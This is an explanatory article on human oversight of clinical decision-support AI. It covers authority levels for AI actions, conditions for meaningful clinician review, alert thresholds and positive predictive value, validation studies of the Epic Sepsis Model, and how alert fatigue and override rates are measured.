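# Human oversight of clinical AI: alert fatigue, adaptive thresholds and co-design in pilots

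## What it means for a clinician to keep the final decision

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient, using fixed rules or artificial intelligence (AI). Hospitals use it to warn that a patient is getting worse, to check prescriptions and, more recently, to comment on the notes a clinician writes. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, reports that two thirds of health care professionals in a recent American Medical Association study said they had brought AI into their work. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), an analysis in *The BMJ*, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it.

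The clinician's review is one form of human oversight, the arrangements by which people can understand, question, correct and stop an AI system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong, and they judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. By that standard, a clinician's signature is valuable only if the review behind it helps reduce harm.

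### From patient data to action

In an invented but ordinary case, a nurse measures a man's vital signs at 2:10 a.m., two days after his bowel surgery. His pulse is 112, he is taking 24 breaths a minute, his temperature is 38.1 °C and his blood pressure is a little low. She types the readings into the electronic health record (EHR), the software staff use to read and write notes, results and orders. A predictive model connected to the record combines them with the man's age, his operation and the evening's blood tests, and returns a score of 0.31. If the model is well calibrated, about 31 of every 100 patients with that score will deteriorate in the next twelve hours. The system sends an alert for any score at or above a threshold, which the hospital has set at 0.25, so it sends one for this man.

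A lower threshold would raise the system's sensitivity, the share of true cases that trigger an alert. It would also reduce specificity, the share of non-cases that trigger no alert, and usually the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that concern a true case. Staff notice the PPV most directly because it determines how often an interruption proves worthwhile.

The hospital also chose to deliver the message as an interruptive alert, which the physician on call must deal with before she continues. A passive display, such as a coloured number beside the patient's name, would not interrupt anyone's work. A hard stop would block an action, such as signing an order, until she met some condition. She walks to the bedside. The man is awake and talking, and his epidural failed an hour ago. Pain would explain the pulse and the breathing but not the temperature. She orders blood cultures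 and a lactate test, holds back the antibiotics suggested in the message, and asks the nurse to repeat the readings in an hour.

If she had closed the message and carried on as before, the EHR would have logged an override, which is a decision to proceed despite an alert. An override can be right or wrong, and the log entry looks the same either way.

The physician at the bedside decides last, after others have chosen what the model predicts, which data it uses, where the threshold lies and who receives the message. *Proposed Policy Positions*, from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), divides "human in the loop" into four loops. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help shape the tool. The governance loop covers who approves it and on what evidence, and the learning loop covers who monitors its performance and manages updates. The physician works in the clinical loop,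 where people accept, modify or override the output. Her decision there is final for that patient, but while making it she cannot change the threshold or find out whether the model has become less accurate since the hospital installed it.

### Rules, predictive models and language models

The kind of software determines what a clinician can check. A fixed-rule alert fires when a prewritten condition is met, such as a doctor ordering amoxicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. The doctor can verify both facts in seconds. When such an alert is wrong, the cause is often an outdated allergy entry or an overly broad rule.

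The model's 0.31 is a probability derived from the records of past patients. Nobody wrote down a condition behind it, and it comes with no short list of reasons for a doctor to check, so she can only compare it with the patient in front of her. How far she should trust it depends heavily on local testing. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter of an online book on AI in academic medical centres, cites figures from the Cleveland Clinic, whose sepsis platform found 46 percent more cases than older tools and cut false alerts tenfold across more than 760,000 patient encounters. The chapter adds that, more often, a vendor's accuracy figure does not hold up at the hospital that buys the tool.

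Language models take in and produce free text. One might comment that a plan omits a follow-up test, or draft the order for that test. Because a comment can be partly right and partly wrong, the clinician has to check each claim against the record. Developers can connect a language model to other software to create an agent, which can take steps as well as write about them. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* contrasts older tools, whose output often ends at a warning or recommendation, with agents that query health records, retrieve guidelines, run calculations and generate reports. Many medical agents work within a predefined set of actions and need explicit human approval for high-impact ones.

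Regulation does not closely match these differences. Toro-Tobon observes that diagnostic AI in radiology counts as medical device software, while hospitals often build their own emergency-department risk scores without regulation, and general-purpose language models in primary care are often unregulated too.

### Five levels of authority

A ward alert and an agent that places orders both leave a clinician "in charge" in some sense, so the phrase needs to be more specific. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels, from A0 to A4. The level depends on who or what has the authority to execute an action, and whether a human authorizes it for the particular case.

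| Level | What the software does | Who authorizes the action | A case that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Gathers and displays information | The clinician, who also works out what to do | A chart of a patient's kidney function over the past year |
| A1, advisory decision support | Warns, ranks or recommends | The clinician, who must also write any order | The ward alert above, or a tool that marks possible bleeding on a head CT scan |
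| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that is ready to run | The clinician, for each case, before release | A filled-in set of sepsis orders awaiting a signature |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within fixed limits | The clinician or hospital, in advance | Insulin-dose instructions that go straight to a patient |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts its scope | The organisation, by standing permission | A hypothetical system that runs a patient's blood-pressure treatment for months |

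Several of these have counterparts in use. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a 2026 chapter, describes a tool from the EHR vendor Epic that can prepopulate order sets. The tool would be A2 if a clinician must sign them. The FDA cleared UpDoc in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. A physician writes in the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that clinicians set UpDoc's targets and limits, and that it may withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help. UpDoc is A3 if clinicians don't approve each dose. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for pathology, where the AI would act alone on a defined subset of cases and advise on the rest. A4 remains mostly a matter for planning. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* describes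 current deployments as still substantially human-supervised.

Liu and Liu put most weight on two boundaries. One is the action-enablement boundary, between A1 and A2. At A1, the software's advice doesn't affect the patient until a clinician turns it into an order. Once the boundary is crossed, the software prepares the order itself, in a form the hospital's systems can execute, and Liu and Liu want the clinician's authorization to be explicit, informed and specific to the case before the order is released. This may save only a few clicks, but it shifts the effort from acting on the advice to rejecting it. A busy physician who ignores the advice at A1 leaves the treatment unchanged, whereas at A2 her quickest option is to agree, and she has to edit or delete the prepared orders if she disagrees.

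The delegation boundary, between A2 and A3, separates systems that wait for authorization from systems that act without anyone authorizing that action at the time. Beyond this boundary, human judgement comes earlier, when a clinician sets the insulin limits, and later, when somebody reviews what the system did. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* likewise distinguishes drafting an order set from placing an order, and argues that oversight matters most before an irreversible or high-consequence action. Some inbox software drafts replies to patients and, in certain configurations, sends them, according to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*. The same model could therefore be A2 in one clinic and A3 in another, so it helps that Liu and Liu classify a task and its action within a given workflow, not the product.

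The scale is a weaker guide to influence. An A1 tool cannot execute anything, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* points out that nominally advisory output can carry great weight when clinicians routinely defer to it or when the institution makes it difficult to depart from. Liu and Liu include decision influence in a system's description but do not use it to set the level. A risk score that every surgeon follows would therefore stay at A1, even though it would in practice determine who gets an operation.

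Among other scales, *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* starts from manual work with no autonomy, and *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* sorts tasks into four tiers, with tier 0 for those that a physician must lead because the stakes are high or the output is hard to verify. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the association released a non-binding framework for agentic AI on October 13, 2026, based on the principle that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence". Liu and Liu themselves ask for independent tests of whether different people would classify the same system alike. They also treat greater autonomy as optional; a hospital may have good reason to stay at A1 or A2.

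### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

The levels define who must approve an action, but not whether that approval is meaningful. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen address this problem in a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Duke Health's summary, *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they argue that human judgement protects patients only if the clinician has knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene.

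The physician on the night ward needs to know what the 0.31 predicts, which patients' data the developers used, and what the model leaves out. It had no data on the failed epidural. Many clinicians have not been prepared for such questions. AMIA remarks that they train for years in medicine, not computation, yet are expected to understand algorithms well enough to override them at the bedside. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Law that a programme there now helps clinicians understand medical AI and its problems, but that many physicians trained before anyone taught this.

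Walking to the bedside and examining the man might take ten minutes. A physician with six such messages open and an admission waiting downstairs will not spend that long on each.

A clinician may have the authority to overrule an AI tool but find it hard to use. Toro-Tobon gives the case of an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. To override it, the endocrinologist must document the reasons, reassure the patient and justify forgoing a biopsy, and faces liability for the delay if the tool was right. Clinician autonomy, the real freedom to accept, change or reject advice on professional grounds, depends on this added work and legal risk as much as on any written policy.

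Practical ability means that the clinician can carry out her decision, for example by cancelling an order before the pharmacy acts on it or by reaching someone who can switch the tool off. Gaube and colleagues write that intervention depends on both understanding that action is necessary and having the control to take it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* gives nearly the same list and adds that the clinician must be able to proceed safely when the system is unavailable.

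The four conditions rest on argument, not on a trial, and the agreement between several writers does not show how much each condition contributes to safety. The conditions do make it easy to see how a safeguard can be ineffective. Suppose the hospital moves its sepsis tool to A2. The software now fills in the orders, and the physician must click "Reviewed and approved" before they go through. The screen shows the score but not what went into it. The staffing plan allows her about one second per approval, which is only enough time to click. If she declines, she has to justify her decision to the sepsis committee on a form. Declining also closes the window but leaves the orders in the queue, where a colleague may sign them an hour later. The hospital can record who gave each approval and when, even though none of the four conditions is met.

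*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that a nominal human checkpoint may preserve procedural compliance while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged. Abulibdeh (2026) uses the phrase "symbolic reassurance" in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet*. Gaube and colleagues consider the worst result to be an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

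Critics disagree about the remedy. Price, whose article The Regulatory Review discusses, thinks current policy relies too much on individual clinicians to review each recommendation, and wants to reduce that role. According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, a viewpoint in *JAMA* goes much further, arguing that for cognitive tasks AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI. Its writers include the chief executive of an AI health company and the founder of a venture capital firm, so some of them have a commercial interest in the answer. The evidence is mixed. In an analysis of 52 studies that Hindustan Times cites, clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the human-AI teams outperformed both the human and the AI working separately.

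A more modest remedy is to share oversight among several people. In Gaube and colleagues' head-CT example, the radiologist or emergency clinician who reads the scan shares it with a senior radiologist, who audits decisions, and clinical safety officers, who watch for drift in the model. Van de Sande and colleagues also want the four conditions in place from procurement to decommissioning, so that safety does not depend on one person staying alert at night.

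### Ignoring the alert and trusting it too much

Even a clinician with time and authority can err by dismissing a correct alert or by following bad advice. If 19 of every 20 alerts on a ward are false, a nurse who learns to dismiss them will be right nearly every time, but will miss the patient whose alert is real. Alert fatigue is a decline in appropriate responses that people attribute to too many alerts, or too many unhelpful ones, though researchers measure it in several ways. The opposite error is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on its silence, when other evidence should lead one to disagree. If a tool gives good advice 19 times out of 20, a physician who stops checking it will also usually be right, but will pass the tool's errors on to her patients. Experiments with clinicians have tested how often automation bias happens.

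*The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, sets the goal as calibrated trust, with staff "neither reflexively dismissing the AI nor blindly accepting its outputs". Correcting one of these failures can worsen the other. If the hospital raises its threshold from 0.25 to 0.40, the night physician will probably get fewer alerts, and a larger share of them will be true, so she will have better reason to believe each one. But the man with the failed epidural and the score of 0.31 will no longer trigger an alert, and she may take that to mean he is fine.

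## How a risk score becomes an alert, and why many alerts are false

Raising a threshold trades false alerts for missed patients, and three numbers determine the terms of the trade. Sensitivity and specificity describe how the system performs at a given threshold. The third number is prevalence, the share of patients who are true cases, which depends on the ward and not on the software. Together they determine the positive predictive value (PPV):

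PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator of the fraction is the share of all patients who are true cases and trigger an alert. The denominator adds the share who trigger an alert but are not cases. When a condition is rare, non-cases are so numerous that even a small error rate among them can produce more false alerts than true ones.

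### Two settings for one ward

Suppose a surgical unit treats 1,000 patients and 40 of them deteriorate, a prevalence of 4 percent. The hospital can run its model at a lower threshold (setting A) or a higher one (setting B).

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| True alerts | 32 | 24 |
| Missed patients | 8 | 16 |
| False alerts | 96 | about 29 |
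| PPV | 25% | about 45% |

At setting A, a specificity of 90 percent means that a tenth of the unit's 960 patients who will not deteriorate, or 96 patients, still trigger an alert. These false alerts make up three of every four alerts at that setting.

If each alert takes ten minutes at the bedside, setting A uses about 21 hours of clinicians' time and setting B about 9. Setting B also misses eight more patients who deteriorate, or one for roughly every eight false alerts it avoids. Staff would notice the drop in alerts at once, but they would have much more trouble noticing the eight missed patients because the system sends no alert for them.

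Prevalence can affect the PPV as much as the threshold does. If the hospital keeps setting A but moves the model to a unit where 20 percent of patients deteriorate, the PPV rises to 67 percent. On a ward where 1 percent do, it falls to about 7 percent, even though sensitivity and specificity are the same in all three places.

### When an alert is worth sending

A simple rule follows from weighing the two outcomes of an alert. Let B be the net benefit of a true alert, after subtracting the trouble of responding to it, and C the harm of a false one. If a patient's probability of being a true case is p, an alert brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × C. It is worth sending when the first exceeds the second:

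p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + B)

If a true alert does 19 times as much good as a false one does harm, the threshold should be 1/20, or 5 percent. For patients just above that threshold, about 19 of every 20 alerts will be false, but the alerts will still do more good than harm overall. A high rate of false alerts can therefore be the intended result of a sensible threshold, and does not by itself prove that the model is bad.

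The rule also works in reverse, so any threshold implies a ratio of benefit to harm, even if nobody chose that ratio. The night ward's threshold of 0.25 makes sense if catching a deteriorating patient is worth three wasted visits, and a threshold of 0.40 makes sense if it is worth only one and a half. If a committee thinks catching a patient is worth more than its threshold implies, the threshold is probably too high.

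The calculation needs calibrated probabilities. If only 10 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.25 deteriorate, a hospital that meant to accept three false alerts for each true one at that threshold will get nine. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be miscalibrated, since halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged.

C is hard to estimate even with a well-calibrated model. It includes the physician's ten minutes, any harm to the patient who waits meanwhile, and any unnecessary blood tests or antibiotics. It also grows with the number of alerts, because clinicians respond less when they get more of them, so a false alert can make the next true one less useful. B is also uncertain because it should include only benefits that would not have happened without the alert, and an alert about a patient the team is already treating may have none.

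### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is well suited to early warning because prompt treatment matters and the first signs are vague. Epic released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on records of 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalizations, about 7 percent.

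The researchers measured overall accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The model scored 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

At a threshold score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18 percent of the total, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, so its sensitivity was 33 percent and its specificity about 83 percent. Putting those figures and the prevalence into the formula gives a PPV of 12 percent, which matches the reported value. Only 183 of the sepsis cases it caught involved patients who had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to review about 38 flagged hospitalizations to find one such case.

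Part of the gap between the two AUROC figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. His team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh objected that Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients, though he did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

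### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that combines many small decision trees and that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it prospectively in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had each tuned the model locally. To compare the sites fairly, they chose a threshold for each site that gave 60 percent sensitivity.

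| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis prevalence among analysed encounters | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Positive scores to evaluate per true one, sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

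The new version outperformed the old one at every site. When run silently on the same patients, the first version had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7 to 14 percent. But the alerts staff receive improved less than the accuracy figures. At Michigan, the PPV was 12 percent in the 2021 study and 13 percent in the new one. The new version caught 60 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent in the earlier study, but the two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough.

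MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four, but a larger share of Oregon's alerts were true because sepsis was more than three times as common among Oregon's patients. A hospital that chose a model by its AUROC alone could not predict this difference. It also could not copy another hospital's threshold, because a score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory.

Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the 60 percent figure excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in that period. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42 percent of all cases there.

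*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy of the second version in silent mode, in which the software logged its scores without showing them to clinicians. The test covered 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the research definition on which the hospitals had trained the model. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model would have caught 82 percent of cases and flagged 21 percent of all encounters, with a PPV of 11 percent. That is about 4,800 true alerts and 37,000 false ones in under six months.

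Some alerts were true under one definition of sepsis and false under another, although the patient and the score were the same. There were 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3 and 2,366 under a definition based on the federal hospital-quality measure. The AUROC was higher under the federal definition, at 0.94, but the PPV at the balanced threshold for that definition was only 7 percent.

The C / (C + B) rule would also be hard to apply to these scores. They run from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk, and Dutta and colleagues judged the calibration relatively poor. The PPV never exceeded 50 percent, even at high thresholds that few patients reached. Their decision curve analysis, which weighs benefit against harm in the same way across a range of thresholds, found a net benefit only at low thresholds, where a false alert is given little weight. Before applying the rule, a hospital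 using the model would have to work out from its own records what proportion of patients at each score developed sepsis.

Hospitals have been slow to switch to the second version. Epic reported that 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the first. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models. It also cited the four-system validation. The reply is a fair defence of the second version, but it offers little reassurance to hospitals still using the first.

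### What an accuracy figure leaves out

AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. A model with a high AUROC can still produce alerts that are too late, repetitive or about things staff already know.

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, checked the timing of the first version's alerts in two emergency departments in Houston, using 145,885 encounters from 2023. Among the 2,253 encounters that had both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The PPV was 31 percent when a true alert meant sepsis at any point in the hospital stay, but 7.6 percent when it meant sepsis within the six hours after the alert. The second figure may be too low, because the paper gives 550 cases in that window in one place and 1,126 in another, but a PPV is still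 hard to interpret without a time window.

An alert can also come before the official onset of sepsis and still be too late to help, if a clinician already suspects it. When a physician orders a blood culture or antibiotics, the order enters the record and can raise the score. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of this effect on 77,000 adults whom the model's first version had scored during ordinary care. With predictions from the whole stay included, the model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time. The figure fell to 62 percent when the researchers kept only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance, when they kept only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's accuracy seems to have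 depended on clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

The second version does better on this test. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases it caught, the model's median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. At Oregon the median was 3.4 hours, but in about a quarter of those cases the model had practically no lead. These figures cover only cases that clinicians eventually recognized, because the definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC under Sepsis-3 held up when they kept only predictions from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but dropped to 0.75 when they kept only those from before the first lactate test. A lactate order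 may be an earlier sign that a clinician is worried.

Studies that count patients rather than predictions leave out repeated alerts. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, or 288 scores in a three-day stay. A study that counts each patient once typically keeps only the highest score, so a patient who crossed the threshold six times counts as one alert in the PPV, even though the nurse may have received six.

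In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues calculated the second version's accuracy by patient and by prediction on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine. By patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5 percent, or about six false alerts for each true one. To calculate accuracy by prediction, they took the highest score from the previous two hours, every hour, and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4 percent, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

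Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient count is biased in the model's favour. For a patient with sepsis, it used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any false alerts earlier in the stay. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay, but the median stay was under five hours, which left little time for a false alert. Their own method depends on the time windows they chose, and Tufts had not tuned the model to its patients. The tuned copy at Mass General Brigham reached 0.84 when Dutta and colleagues counted by prediction, so the drop to 0.62 may not be typical.

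Many hospitals limit repeat alerts by muting the system for a patient for some hours after the first alert. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute would substantially reduce the number of alerts but leave the PPV low. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same mute at Tufts, the AUROC fell further, to 0.53. They suspect that early false alerts, which were common in patients who later developed sepsis, had muted the system in the hours just before onset.

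## What alert fatigue is and how it is measured

Clinicians dismiss most of the alerts they receive, and hospitals commonly put this down to alert fatigue. The term covers behaviour with quite different causes. A physician who closes a sepsis alert may have been too busy to read it, may have stopped believing sepsis alerts months ago, or may have read it and rightly decided that the patient needed nothing more. The EHR logs an override in all three cases. Sending fewer alerts would help a physician who is short of time, but one who has lost confidence needs alerts that are right more often, and one who decided correctly doesn't need to change.

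### Three explanations for an ignored alert

Overload occurs when more alerts arrive than a clinician has time or attention to sort, so she misses some that matter. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a randomized trial of public health messages in which each additional message per week lowered recipients' odds of recalling the content by 41 percent. They also cite a chart review of drug-interaction alerts in which the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time.

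Learned discounting comes from experience with unreliable alerts. People tend to respond to a signal about as often as it has proved reliable, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. A clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, often disagreed with the sepsis flag and doubted it had ever helped catch a new case. First impressions may matter a good deal. In *Stakeholder Perspectives on an Inpatient Hypoglycemia Informatics Alert*, a resident warned that if a new alert was inaccurate at launch, people would decide to ignore it.

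In a correct rejection, the clinician overrides an alert because it does not apply to the patient. Opioid allergy alerts provide many examples. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, analysed 342,338 of them from two Boston hospitals over ten years. The override rate rose during that time and reached 89.7 percent in 2013. But 38 percent of the recorded reactions did not involve the immune system. Many were side effects such as an upset stomach, and a doctor may reasonably prescribe morphine again to a patient who had one.

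The explanations overlap, and one physician may do all three things in a single shift. But they predict different patterns, which researchers can look for if someone has checked each alert against the patient's chart.

| Explanation | What the clinician does | What the records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Runs out of time to sort the alerts | Staff miss more true alerts when many arrive together, even of a usually reliable type, and fewer when the ward is quiet |
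| Learned discounting | Assumes the alert is false because earlier ones were | Staff miss true alerts mainly of the types that have often been wrong, even when the ward is quiet |
| Correct rejection | Judges that the alert does not apply | Reviewers agree with nearly all the overrides, and staff still act on the true alerts |

None of these patterns can be seen in a count of overrides, and even a rising count is ambiguous. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about painkillers that might not suit a patient's genes. Clinicians became more likely to override with each additional alert. Fatigue could explain this, but the system also sent alerts for refills, so many of the later ones may have concerned patients who were already taking the drug without trouble.

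### What override rates show

Override rates are easy to get from the EHR, and many studies report them. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) is a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, that covers 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. Its meta-analysis found an overall override rate of 79.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 73.0 to 86.7 percent). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

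If a hospital's clinicians override 90 percent of alerts and only a tenth of those alerts call for action, clinicians who judged every alert correctly would have the same override rate. Many sepsis alerts have a positive predictive value near 10 percent. The updated Epic model achieved 13 percent at Michigan, so clinicians who made no errors would override 87 percent of its alerts, assuming one alert per encounter.

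A physician can override an alert and still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts. Their most common reason, given for 33 percent of overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. For another 27 percent, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they did, about 60 percent of the overrides were partly acceptances. The log doesn't show whether they followed through, and some may have chosen "will monitor" because it was convenient.

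Someone with access to the patient's chart has to judge whether an override was appropriate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of overrides, many of which had pharmacists or physicians make that judgement. In the studies that reported results by alert type, reviewers judged 83 to 100 percent of allergy alert overrides appropriate, compared with 0 to 84 percent of drug interaction overrides. (The review's abstract gives wider ranges, probably by mistake, since their outer values appear in its table as override rates.) Reviewers agreed closely in the studies that measured agreement, so much of the variation probably reflects differences between alerts, between hospitals, or in the criteria for an appropriate override. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with inappropriate overrides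 making up 3.2 percent to over 90 percent of the total.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant drug interaction alerts, and clinicians accepted 40 percent of the 24,849 that remained. The researchers picked the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and reviewed eight overrides from each. Even in this group, 68 percent of the overrides were appropriate. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to real risks, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or a dangerous excess of serotonin.

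There is less evidence of actual harm. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. Slight and colleagues estimated that US clinicians dismissed about 57.6 million alerts about possible drug harms in 2014. They estimated that 5.5 million of these dismissals were inappropriate and led to roughly 196,600 adverse drug events, or between three and four for every thousand alerts dismissed.

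Some writers nevertheless treat the override rate as a sign of fatigue in itself. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) includes high override rates in its definition of alert fatigue. This makes the argument circular, because a hospital where careful doctors override many irrelevant alerts would have alert fatigue by definition.

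### Two wards with the same override rate

In a hypothetical example, two wards each receive 200 alerts in a month, and staff on each ward override 180. A pharmacist and a physician then review every alert and decide whether it needed action.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 200 | 200 |
| Overridden | 180 (90%) | 180 (90%) |
| Alerts that needed action | 22 | 60 |
| Of these, acted on | 20 (91%) | 20 (33%) |
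| Wrongly overridden | 2 | 40 |
| Correctly overridden | 178 | 140 |
| Appropriate responses, of all alerts | 198 (99%) | 160 (80%) |

Ward A's staff sorted their alerts almost perfectly, and the main problem there is that the hospital sends so many useless ones. Ward B's staff failed to act on two of every three alerts that mattered. A manager who saw only the override rates would treat the two wards alike and might switch off alerts that ward B's patients need.

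The last row of the table understates the problem on ward B, because correct dismissals of irrelevant alerts make up most of the ward's 80 percent rate of appropriate responses. If ward A's staff dismissed every alert unread, they would still respond appropriately 89 percent of the time. A hospital therefore needs to look separately at the alerts that needed action.

The table also does not prove that ward B has alert fatigue, which implies that staff once responded better than they do now. Ward B's staff may never have acted on more than a third of these alerts, perhaps because nobody explained them or because the messages go to the wrong person.

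### A definition based on decline

Researchers have rarely measured such a decline. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched systematic reviews of alerts aimed at clinicians for working definitions of alert fatigue. Only one of the 22 eligible reviews, by Kane-Gill and colleagues (2017), stated how to tell whether fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts. That number measures exposure, the supposed cause of fatigue, so a ward whose staff handled 500 alerts well would count as more fatigued than one whose staff ignored 50.

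The other 21 reviews reported figures related to alerts without calling them measures of fatigue. Of all 22 reviews, twelve reported the number of alerts, ten the override rate, ten the acceptance rate and only three whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues had planned to compare definitions, but broadened their study when they found so few.

They propose to measure alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after controlling for other influences on how people respond. A larger fall would indicate more severe fatigue. Suppose ward B's staff had acted on 50 of the 60 alerts that needed action six months earlier. Their rate of appropriate responses would then have fallen from 95 to 80 percent for all alerts, and from 83 to 33 percent for those that needed action. If the fall lasted, and neither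 a staffing shortage nor an influx of new doctors explained it, it would count as alert fatigue.

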